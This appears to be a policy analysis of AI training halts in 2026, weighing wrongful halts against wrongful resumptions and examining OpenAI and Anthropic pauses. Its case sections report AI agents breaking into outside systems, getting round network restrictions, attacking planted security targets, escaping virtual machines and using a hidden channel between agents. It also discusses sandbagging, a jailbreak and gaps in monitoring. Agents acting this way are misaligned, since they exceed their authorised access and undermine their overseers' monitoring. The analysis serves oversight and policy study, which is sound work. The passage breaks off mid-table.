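# Wrongly halting safe AI training and wrongly resuming dangerous training: the costs of each error and the evidence needed to lift a halt

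## What counts as a wrongful halt and a wrongful resumption?

Frontier AI training is how a small number of companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models. It has two main stages. In pretraining, the longer and more expensive stage, a model acquires its basic abilities by learning from a very large body of data. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and improves as a scoring process rewards its successful attempts. Developers cannot reliably predict a model's abilities after either stage, so they test it for those that could cause large-scale harm.

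A capability threshold is a level of such an ability that a developer defines in advance, along with what it will do when a model reaches that level. The thresholds that mattered most in 2026 come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The policy covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model at the High threshold would significantly increase an existing risk, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold would open a new route to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards during development. In cybersecurity, a model can reach Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. If a model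 reaches that level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

Deciding that a model has reached a threshold takes judgement. At OpenAI, an internal body called the Safety Advisory Group weighs the results of automated tests alongside other evidence, can ask for deeper study, and makes a recommendation that the company's leadership can accept or reject. A threshold finding is the resulting determination that a model has reached, or may have reached, a level that triggers a halt. A halt is a stop to training, or to a defined part of it, that follows a threshold finding or a safety incident. A reversal withdraws the finding and so ends the halt based on it.

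### The four outcomes

Whoever reviews a halt can keep it or lift it, but has to guess whether the work is safe or too dangerous to continue.

| | The work is in fact safe | The work is in fact dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Halt kept** | **Wrongful halt.** Benefits arrive late or never, and non-participants (states or firms that go on training) gain ground. | Justified halt. The world avoids the risk from this work for as long as the halt lasts. |
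| **Halt lifted** | Justified resumption. The work goes on and its benefits arrive. | **Wrongful resumption.** The world bears a risk of severe harm that a longer halt would have avoided. |

The halt loss, H, is the cost of wrongly keeping a halt for one more review period, which is the time from one decision on the halt to the next. The resumption loss, R, is the extra expected cost of resuming dangerous work now instead of keeping the halt. H and R determine the break-even probability of danger, at which keeping and lifting the halt have equal expected loss.

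The two columns are a simplification, because danger comes in degrees. A training run with a one-in-fifty chance of catastrophe is dangerous, even though it will probably end without one. R is therefore an expected loss, and a resumption can be wrongful even if nothing bad follows.

The top row is also hard to learn from, because a run that would have been harmless and one that would have ended in disaster look much the same if neither took place. Later tests on the halted model can reduce the uncertainty, but an incident can reveal a wrongful resumption more directly. Any tally of past mistakes will therefore tend to undercount wrongful halts.

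"Wrongful halt" and "wrongful resumption" are clearer terms here than "false positive" and "false negative", whose meanings swap with the hypothesis under test. Under OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), when a monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to determine conclusively that the flag is a false positive, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot. The monitor looks for danger, so a false positive is a false alarm, and a pause based on it is a wrongful halt. But if a reviewer later tests whether the same model is safe enough to go on training, a false positive is a dangerous model that passed, which leads to a wrongful resumption. "Type I" and "type II" error have the same problem, because they depend on which hypothesis the tester treats as the default.

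### Three grounds for ending a halt

A request to end a halt can rest on any of three claims: that the model never had the capability, that it has the capability but safeguards are now sufficient, or that the threshold was wrong. Each claim needs different evidence, and only the first, if true, shows that the finding that led to the halt was false.

A developer might withdraw a finding of danger because the model turns out to lack the dangerous capability. When Anthropic placed its model Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections called ASL-3 in May 2025, it wrote that it might remove or adjust them if it concluded that the model had not passed the relevant threshold. But it is hard to show that a model lacks a capability. OpenAI treats any single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools and prompting keep drawing out more. A model may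 fail a test only because the testers did not find the right method. It might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's policy in that case is to find a testing method that overcomes the sandbagging or to assume a conservative upper bound. A few poor scores would therefore be weak grounds for withdrawing a finding.

When the argument for resuming is that safeguards now suffice, the finding still stands, so capability tests are mostly irrelevant and the evidence has to concern containment, monitoring and the model's behaviour. OpenAI's Critical rule allows for this argument, since the halt lasts only until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Read literally, that clause asks for a written standard, but elsewhere the same framework sets a much more demanding requirement, that safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk during development. OpenAI took this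 route with its cyber-capable model Astra, confirming the finding in *Path to Astra* (2026) and resuming work anyway. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, goes further and argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. That would require this kind of evidence even where nobody has made a finding.

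The standard for "sufficient" can change. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that a rival has built or released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own requirements in that field, which could end a halt without any change to the model or its safeguards. OpenAI must then publicly acknowledge the lower requirements, judge that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and remain more protective than the rival.

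The remaining ground is that the threshold was drawn in the wrong place. The model can do what the finding describes, but the ability does not carry the risk that the threshold was meant to mark. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the resulting harm is plausible, measurable, severe, impossible with older tools, and either immediate or beyond remedy, and a threshold might be wrong because the harm fails any one of these tests. The 2025 version of OpenAI's list dropped persuasion and moved nuclear and radiological risks to a category for further research. The company had no Critical models at that point, so no halt depended on the changes.

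That was no longer true in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting a framework that mostly dated from 2023, just as its models approached or reached the critical thresholds. There is a decent case for rewriting it, because people who set thresholds years ahead of the technology will make some too strict and others too lax. But a developer that changes a threshold as its model reaches it also has a great deal to gain from the change, so an outside reviewer should want the argument for it to hold without reference to the halted model.

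The policies have not always distinguished between these grounds. Under the beta version of its framework, OpenAI allowed further development only of models that scored "high" or below after mitigation. A model that lacked a capability could get the same score as a model that had it but whose safeguards contained the risk. The current version assesses capability and safeguards in separate reports, so readers can tell which of the two changed.

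Strictly, a finding is reversed when the model lacked the capability or the threshold was wrong. If safeguards have become good enough, the halt ends but the finding stands. A halt can therefore be wrongful even when the finding is correct, if it continues after a model that really is at Critical has good enough safeguards. Work can also be dangerous without any finding. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test, weeks before the company designated any model Critical. Fortune (2026) reported at the time that safety experts thought OpenAI might already have passed its own red lines.

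### Findings made as a precaution

Sometimes a company finds only that it cannot rule out the capability in question. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) only that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. Anthropic had reasoned in the same way about Claude Opus 4. It had not determined that the model needed ASL-3 protections, but the model scored clearly higher than its predecessor on key tests, so the company could not rule out the need and applied the protections as a precaution. These added defences against theft of the model and against its use for weapons work but stopped no training, so they were less burdensome than a halt based on the same reasoning.

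The statement "we cannot rule it out" can be true when a developer makes it, even if the model later turns out to lack the capability. The developer may have been right to act on it, but the halt still stopped safe work. Such cases could be common. Suppose a developer makes a precautionary finding whenever it puts the chance of a dangerous capability at about 10 per cent. If its estimates are accurate, about nine in ten of those findings will concern models without the capability, and most of the resulting halts will be wrongful unless the work is dangerous for some other reason. The policy might still be worth having if R is large enough compared with H.

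The phrase also leaves open how much doubt is enough. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its AI R&D-4 threshold, which concerns AI systems that do AI research. It added a caveat about how confidently it could rule the threshold out, but did not make a precautionary finding. The two Anthropic decisions concern different capabilities, and the later one may have rested on better evidence. Still, a developer that does not attach a probability to "cannot rule out" has a lot of room to decide either way.

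### Bad decisions and bad outcomes

Whether a halt or resumption is wrongful depends on whether the training was actually dangerous, not on whether the decision was sound. The evidentiary bar is how strong the evidence of safety must be before a halt is lifted. If a well-chosen bar permits resumption when the probability of danger is below 2 per cent, a reviewer who lifts a hundred halts at 1 per cent each should expect about one wrongful resumption without having made a bad decision. A reviewer who lifts a single halt at 40 per cent has decided badly, even though the work is probably safe.

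Telling the two apart afterwards requires separating what the decision-makers could have known from what they learned later. The Hugging Face break-in involves both kinds of information. OpenAI acknowledged in August that its monitoring at the time of the break-in did not cover all training and inference in which models used tools. The company could have known about that gap in July, so the gap belongs in any judgement of how it ran its tests. OpenAI also concluded from retrospective testing that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. Those safeguards already existed in July, but the test results did not, so the results cannot count against anyone's reasoning at the time.

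Judging this fairly requires a dated record. Under its framework, OpenAI documents the reports that reach the Safety Advisory Group, along with the group's decision and reasoning. Employees can request a summary, while outsiders see what the company chooses to publish.

### Who can halt training, and who can lift the halt

OpenAI made its own decisions to halt training in 2026, under its own policies. When it slowed work on Astra, a White House official told reporters that the company had informed the administration voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI does have legal duties, and its Frontier Governance Framework explains how its practices align with California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice. But the company says its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond current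 legal requirements. The firm that imposes such a halt can also lift it, and bears much of the cost while the halt lasts.

Anthropic's most recent delay falls just outside the definition of a halt. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), chief executive Dario Amodei announced on 30 November that the company was delaying pretraining of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, to January, while smaller research continued. He said the company wanted stronger safeguards first and that no safety incident had caused the delay. On the same day, OpenAI proposed something similar for the whole industry. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) describes a plan in which developers would demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and the limits could change as safeguards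 improve. Developers would then stop by default at each threshold, even without a finding against a particular model, but both mistakes in the table would still be possible.

The other way to stop work on a model is by government order. An authority would then decide whether work could resume, and the developer would have to persuade officials who do not share its commercial interest. In his essay, Amodei proposes US legislation under which a regulator could ban the release of a model that proves too dangerous. That power would cover release, and the regulator would need an additional power to halt training.

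No treaty in force appears to contain a procedure for lifting a training halt. The nearest candidate is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe (2026) calls the first legally binding international treaty on keeping AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* explains that the convention can enter into force no sooner than three months after five ratifications, including three by Council members. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, with entries up to mid-June, gave no date for its entry into force. Further ratifications since then would change little, because the chapter outline in *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*,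 on Kris Yotam's wiki, covers legal remedies, risk and impact management, implementation, and cooperation and oversight, but includes no chapter on stopping or restarting training.

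## What did the AI halts of 2026 cost, and what evidence ended them?

In June 2026 the US government forced two AI models off the market, and over the following months OpenAI twice stopped parts of its own training. The government case falls outside the definition of a halt because it concerns the sale of finished models. However, it is the only one of the three cases in which an outside authority decided both when to stop and when to resume.

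### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later it received an export-control directive, an order restricting who may access American technology. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for all customers. Lawyers saw the order as an escalation in the use of export controls. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

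The government cited national security. Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. The company understood the method to be asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws in it. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration in which this turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. It replied that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had that level of ability.

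If weaker models find the same bugs, the demonstration gave an attacker nothing new. But this is weaker evidence about Fable 5 itself, because the same technique might have done more harm against harder targets. One round of capability tests gives only a lower bound for the same reason. Anthropic had better evidence from before the launch, when the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private testers helped it attack the safeguards for thousands of hours. None of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of cyber abilities.

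Anthropic conceded that somebody would probably find a broad jailbreak eventually, and that narrower ones work against every safeguard in the industry. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to withdraw a model, developers would have to stop releasing new models. So the two sides may have disagreed about the standard for withdrawing a model as much as about the facts. But Anthropic accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process grounded in technical facts.

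This evidence suggests the suspension was wrongful, but it comes from Anthropic, whose product the government had suspended. Officials may have known more than they told the company.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 came back with a new classifier to screen requests, which also blocked some legitimate ones. If officials lifted the controls because the classifier had improved the safeguards, their decision is little evidence of whether the original concern was sound.

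The most visible harm was 18 days without a model that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The classifier added a burden that continued after the suspension. Users had already complained that Fable 5's safeguards were too broad, and Anthropic had accepted another drawback by keeping customer data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. A developer that badly wants a suspension lifted has a reason to accept an overly strict filter, because its users will bear much of the inconvenience.

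Anthropic could keep training new models throughout, although some research may have slowed because its foreign employees lost access to the two existing models. The case is therefore a poor guide to the losses a training halt would cause.

### OpenAI's August pause

OpenAI began restricting its research immediately after the Hugging Face break-in in July. It stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then decided case by case which work could resume. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. It kept its largest planned run on hold longer, until 28 August, and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

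The break-in was one reason for the slowdown. The other was the announcement on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. Axios reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, and that Astra had played no part in the break-in. After the break-in, OpenAI had to show that it could contain and monitor its agents. For Astra, it also had to establish what the model could do.

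OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not give a sum. It did estimate that ongoing monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20 per cent of the inference being monitored (inference means running a model rather than updating it). A company with a fixed supply of computing power would therefore get through about a sixth less monitored work. Over a year, that is nearly nine weeks of such work, compared with the two weeks lost to the pause. The comparison is rough, because the overhead varies a lot between workloads and the estimate leaves out the computing power spent on updating the model. Still, the safeguards that allow a halt to end may lead to more lost work than the halt itself. That loss does not add to the halt loss, H, because it occurs after work resumes. If anything, the safeguards reduce H slightly,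 because a resumed run would get less done.

The losses from a halt also depend on which work resumes first. A ban on running code with frontier models stops much of the safety research that could show whether the ban is still needed. OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment work when moving to the new environments, which should have shortened the wait for evidence.

OpenAI's conditions for restarting the largest run covered both security and model behaviour. It required stronger isolation for any work that executed untrusted code, and designed its network controls so that one compromised component would not by itself open a route to the internet. For models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol, it extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that used tools. Meanwhile, it used smaller training runs to check the safeguards and gather evidence of how the models behaved.

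Four days after the restart, OpenAI published some of its test results for Astra. One test was based on the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI gave models the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had gone wrong in July and planted targets in the surrounding security systems, to see whether a model would attack those instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its usual safeguards, attacked them in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. In another test, Astra never tried to get round an automatic reviewer that had refused it permission. OpenAI's work on long-horizon models, which work for extended periods, gives some support for building tests from past failures. It found that improving on such tests led to safer behaviour in actual use.

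These results are encouraging, but the published tests covered the existing version of Astra, and the run that OpenAI had restarted was meant to produce future versions. Training can change the behaviour that the tests measured. At the end of September, OpenAI decided not to release a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI withheld the release but did not halt training. Less than a month before, however, it had described the earlier Astra as its most aligned model to date, so good results for one version did not reliably predict how the next would behave.

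Later discoveries make the decision to pause in August and strengthen monitoring look justified. METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that evaluate AI safety, each placed a researcher inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. On 22 October they announced that they had found several new weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. They assessed the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told them that it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The review therefore cannot show whether the restarts in August and October were safe.

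OpenAI also discovered on 11 August that an agent had gained unauthorised access to an Australian health services portal on 18 June, nearly eight weeks earlier, as Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reported. When the company began stopping work in July, it did not yet know how often its agents had exceeded their limits.

### How the Astra finding held up

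OpenAI took 25 days to move from "cannot rule out" to a confirmed Critical finding. Astra first got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but the result was hard to interpret because information about those flaws might have been in its training data. So OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate expert-led assessments, it found unknown weaknesses in a well-defended browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks.

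The expert assessments probably matter most here, because the Critical threshold concerns unknown flaws in well-defended real systems, which a benchmark of known flaws only partly tests. OpenAI was judging its own model, but it had less reason than usual to overstate the danger, since a Critical finding brought stricter requirements. A company may gain from advertising how capable its model is, though.

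The precautionary finding of 7 August was therefore right about the capability. That counts against calling the resulting delay wrongful but does not settle the matter, and one case is little evidence of how often precautionary findings are right. OpenAI continued some Astra work on a smaller scale under stricter controls, and restarted the large run before it announced the confirmed finding. By then its case for resuming rested on its safeguards, so the confirmation did not require it to stop again.

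### OpenAI's September pause

On 20 September, an agent in training got round its internet restrictions through a gap in OpenAI's network filtering. It was trying to identify the author of a blog post from a set of clues. When its approved search tool failed, it tried other routes, reached a public chatbot and sent it nearly 20 questions. According to OpenAI's report, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the company stopped the affected run and later decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

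Press accounts differ on the date of the incident. Singh, in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, put it on 2 September, but OpenAI's original report and its 23 October post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), both give 20 September. The earlier date would make it look as though OpenAI kept training for weeks after the breach. Accounts of what caused the pause also differ. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, places it after OpenAI disclosed that agents had accessed government websites without authorisation, whereas the company's report ties it to the chatbot incident.

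Training resumed on 1 October. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* puts the stop at 11 days, the time from the incident to the restart. The full pause may have been somewhat shorter, because OpenAI stopped one run first and the others later.

Under the stated conditions for ending the pause, OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and do more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. To close the gap, it added blocks at two independent layers, either of which should be enough to prevent a recurrence. For the red-teaming, it had teams of agents, powered by its most cyber-capable models, look for ways out of its research environments.

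OpenAI reported that the agents found no route to the internet that they could "easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". They may still have found routes that were harder to exploit or that the monitors would have caught. After the July break-in, OpenAI had kept connections to a few services, such as logging and authentication, and the agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of these services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. They also escaped from virtual machines, the simulated computers that separate an agent from the real computer, and found a hidden way to communicate with each other. OpenAI fixed or reported what they found and restricted the network further.

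It is hard to know how reassuring this should be. The search found real weaknesses, and OpenAI is safer for having repaired them, but testers who find a flaw almost everywhere they look have probably missed some. A second search after the repairs would be more informative, particularly if equally capable testers found much less. OpenAI has reserved computing power for continuous red-teaming, so it should eventually have that evidence.

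The tests also covered a more limited kind of training than OpenAI had run earlier in the year. Before the September incident, OpenAI had cut frontier training off from the live internet and given its models a stored copy of the web, and it kept that restriction when it restarted. The restriction limits what a model can reach if something goes wrong, which lowers the resumption loss, R. It also means that OpenAI had to justify restarting only offline training. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reported that the restriction will stay until improved safeguards "justify broader internet access", but gave no detail on the improvements, so the standard of evidence for lifting it is very vague.

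Nobody has put a figure on the cost of the September pause either. OpenAI permanently abandoned the affected run, although the training process had correctly penalised the agent's behaviour, and used a vast amount of computing power on red-teaming. Opinions differ on how burdensome it is to work offline. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, objected that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would essentially mean moving research teams into them. He doubted that the gain in safety was worth the burden for a company acting alone. In September, an OpenAI security engineer had similarly said that training draws on many different tools and that thousands of researchers build and change the environments. OpenAI now maintains that training and most evaluation do not need the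 live internet. If so, the lasting burden may be modest, but the company has an interest in presenting its policy as workable.

The September pause does not look wrongful. In its documented argument that the training was safe, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. Its later analysis undermined both assumptions. Mediafax reported that other agents had reached outside services by similar means, and that monitoring had underrated the seriousness of some of these cases. In some, the reviewing process had treated an agent's failure to get the information it was searching for as a sign that it had never made contact.

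This also casts doubt on the August restart. In August OpenAI had described network controls designed to withstand a single compromise, but just over three weeks after the large run restarted, an agent got out through a single misconfiguration. The agent may have belonged to a different run, and sending questions to a chatbot does little harm. But whether a resumption is wrongful depends on the risk at the time, and containment was weaker than OpenAI believed when it resumed training. The August restart is the most plausible case of wrongful resumption in 2026, though the strength of that case depends on what a more persistent or more capable model could have done with the same opening.

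### Anthropic's training environments and OpenAI's new reviews

Anthropic said at the end of August that it had paused some of its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks that summer. In July, it had disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during testing. InfoCom reported that Anthropic began limiting its newest models' access to the open internet in October, about two weeks before OpenAI announced its own restriction. Pausing selected environments should disrupt training less than stopping the whole programme, because a model can keep learning from the others. But it works only if the developer can tell which environments are dangerous, which may be difficult, since OpenAI's September incident began with an ordinary search task.

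By November OpenAI had made the stopping points routine. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. The Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. OpenAI acknowledges that the requirements slow its releases. Delays that once came from occasional halts now come partly from regular reviews, and they will be harder to notice because no single announcement marks them.

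Stopping has also become faster. In September, monitoring detected the agent's contact with the chatbot within about 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for roughly another two and a half hours. It had not stopped automatically as expected, and staff were unsure whether it should have. According to IT之家, OpenAI has since built a control that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, though someone still has to decide to give the order. Staff can act on weaker evidence if a stop is quick and easy to undo.

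Outside reviewers had examined OpenAI's monitoring during the summer, and a broader programme followed after both restarts. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would begin assessing the company's models and safeguards from inside. In August and October, OpenAI had set the conditions for resuming and judged for itself whether it had met them. In its September guidelines, OpenAI said it aspired to require full safety cases, which are structured arguments, before training continues, but doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

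### Comparing the cases

Neither of OpenAI's pauses ended with a finding being withdrawn. The Astra finding stood, and the September pause was based on an incident rather than a finding. So we have examples from 2026 of the evidence a developer will accept for its own safeguards, but none of the evidence that should persuade a reviewer to withdraw a finding.

These cases are also weak evidence of what a long halt would cost. Each halt lasted weeks, which is probably too short for rivals to gain a lasting lead or for researchers to leave. A company that can end its own halt will tend to choose one it can afford, so a halt imposed from outside could cost considerably more per week. Neither company has published accounts that separate the cost of stopping from the cost of the safeguards it added during the halt.

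| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's August pause | OpenAI's September pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What stopped** | Public access to two models; training could continue | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment, and the largest planned run | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models |
| **Trigger** | Export-control directive, apparently over a jailbreak | Hugging Face break-in, then a precautionary finding on Astra | An agent in training reached the internet on 20 September |
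| **Duration** | 18 days | Two weeks for most of the paused training; largest run held until 28 August | Up to 11 days |
| **Reported cost** | Lost access for all users; afterwards, some blocked legitimate requests | "Great cost and delays", with no sum; monitoring at about 20 per cent of the inference monitored | One run abandoned; heavy use of computing power for red-teaming; no sum |
| **What preceded the restart** | A new classifier; the government made the decision | New isolation and monitoring requirements, and behaviour tests on smaller runs | Gap closed at two layers, red-teaming and repairs; training stayed offline |
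| **Does the stop look wrongful?** | Probably, on Anthropic's evidence | No; the restart is more doubtful | No |

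## What is lost when safe training stays halted?

A training halt delays the next model but doesn't stop people from using and paying for existing ones, so a developer's current revenue is a poor measure of the halt loss, H. The loss is the difference between what people could have done with the next model and what they do with existing ones while they wait.

Revenue also leaves out most of what users gain. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What is Generative AI Worth?* that in March 2026 generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to American adults, beyond what they paid for it. Worldwide consumer revenue from the main tools was about $14 billion in 2025. If the next model brings a similar ratio of benefit to revenue, a developer that counts only its own lost sales will greatly underestimate how much everyone else loses from its halt.

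### The parts of the loss

The largest loss is probably that better models arrive later. If a halt lasts three months and development then resumes at its old pace, the halted model arrives three months late, and so does every model built on it. The developer might make up some of the time. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a review by Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), explains that AI companies test new methods in many small training runs and use the successful methods in the large final run. It cites an estimate that better methods make models three times more efficient each year. At that rate, a run that starts three months late needs about a quarter less computing power to reach the same result. But the developer gets this saving only if the small runs continue during the halt.

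Chips left idle during a halt are also a loss, because computing time can't be stored. But developers use their data centres for research, training and serving customers, so a halted company can put much of its capacity to other work. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a company whose computing power doubles every six months. After a year's delay it has four times as much, so it can repeat its original research schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. Every advance still comes a year late, and customers forgo some services in the meantime. The company could use the spare capacity to catch up, which would reduce the halt loss but fit the same advances into less time.

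A halt might also discourage investment. Gulf News' *IMF says AI could transform economic policy* (2026) reports an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI-related investment added 0.5 percentage points to US growth in 2025. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, puts the recent contribution at about 1.3 points, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). A halt of a few weeks would hardly affect this spending, since data centres take years to plan and build. If people came to expect long or repeated halts, investors might cut back and researchers might leave. The loss would still be smaller than the drop in spending, because the money and people could go to other useful work.

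Delayed science may matter more than any of this. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a survey of 69 economists, along with AI experts and skilled forecasters, that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The economists agreed that AI could add most to growth by speeding up research. Scientists keep their existing tools during a halt, and a halt on frontier training need not stop work on specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which biologists use in protein research. The discoveries at risk are those that need a stronger general model. If such a model would have led to a new drug, the drug comes later, though perhaps by less than the length of the halt if clinical trials are the bottleneck. The loss is permanent for patients who die waiting, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has based an argument about the timing of AI as a whole on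 this point.

For society, most of these losses are delays, since people still get the benefits later. The main exceptions are the deaths, the wasted computing time and any lead that non-participants gain and keep.

### What a three-month delay costs

Suppose a new model would bring benefits of $100 billion a year on top of what existing models provide, and a halt delays it by three months. People lose a quarter of a year's benefits, or $25 billion. After that they receive $100 billion a year, as they would have without the halt.

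*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of when to release AI models that anyone can download, includes a formula that makes this more exact. It values a stream of benefits in today's money, using a discount rate because people generally prefer to have things sooner. If benefits of *b* a year start after a delay of *τ* years and then last indefinitely, they are worth *e*^(−*ρτ*) × *b*/*ρ* today, where *ρ* is the discount rate. Without the delay they would be worth *b*/*ρ*. The loss is the difference:

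(*b*/*ρ*) × (1 − *e*^(−*ρτ*))

With *b* at $100 billion and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the benefits are worth about $3.3 trillion in total. The loss then depends on the length of the delay:

| Delay | Loss | Share of total value |
|---|---|---|
| One month | $8 billion | 0.25% |
| Three months | $25 billion | 0.75% |
| One year | $99 billion | 3% |
| Ten years | $864 billion | 26% |
| For ever | $3,333 billion | 100% |

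For short halts, the loss is almost exactly proportional to the length of the halt. The study also subtracts a separate cost for each year of waiting, which could represent the cost of idle chips and staff in a training halt.

New technology rarely delivers its full benefit at once. If firms took ten years to learn to use the model, and the benefits rose steadily to $100 billion a year, a three-month delay would cost about $2.5 billion a year for a decade. In today's money that is about $22 billion, not much less than before. But most of the loss would come years later, when few people would still connect it with the halt.

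### How much better AI is worth

The $100 billion was only an example, and economists disagree widely about the real figure. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise US total factor productivity, the output from given amounts of labour and capital, by only about 0.07 percentage points a year. He multiplied together the share of economic activity in tasks that AI could affect, the share of those tasks worth automating, the average saving on each, and labour's share of the value produced.

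Later estimates have mostly been higher, often using the same formula. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares their inputs. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, also writing in 2024, thought that AI could affect 60 per cent of the economy, compared with Acemoglu's 20 per cent, and that firms would find it profitable to automate half of the affected tasks, compared with his 23 per cent. They also assumed a larger saving per task, and their result was about ten times his. *AI Economics* (2026) attributes the gap between Acemoglu's estimate and one by Anthropic to a different input, the time AI saves on each task, which Acemoglu took from controlled experiments.

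In a 2026 paper hosted on Anthropic's website, Anton Korinek and four colleagues used similar inputs to set out three scenarios for the six years to 2030, with productivity gains ranging from 0.7 per cent in the modest scenario to 13.4 per cent in the extreme one. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, modelled 65 US industries and how they affect each other, and found that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, recently produced a lower estimate, which Cunningham (2025) lists in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* as a total gain of 1.5 per cent by 2035. That estimate leaves out any new products that AI makes possible.

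We can estimate the cost of delay from these figures by assuming that the US economy produces $30 trillion a year, that a gain in productivity brings an equal gain in output, and that a halt delays AI's whole contribution by one month. Before discounting, the total loss over all later years is then one month's worth of the gain that AI eventually brings.

| Estimate | Method | Productivity gain | Loss per month of delay |
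|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | Four-number formula | 0.66% over ten years | $17 billion |
| Korinek and colleagues, 2026, modest | Scenario for AI progress and adoption | 0.7% over six years | $18 billion |
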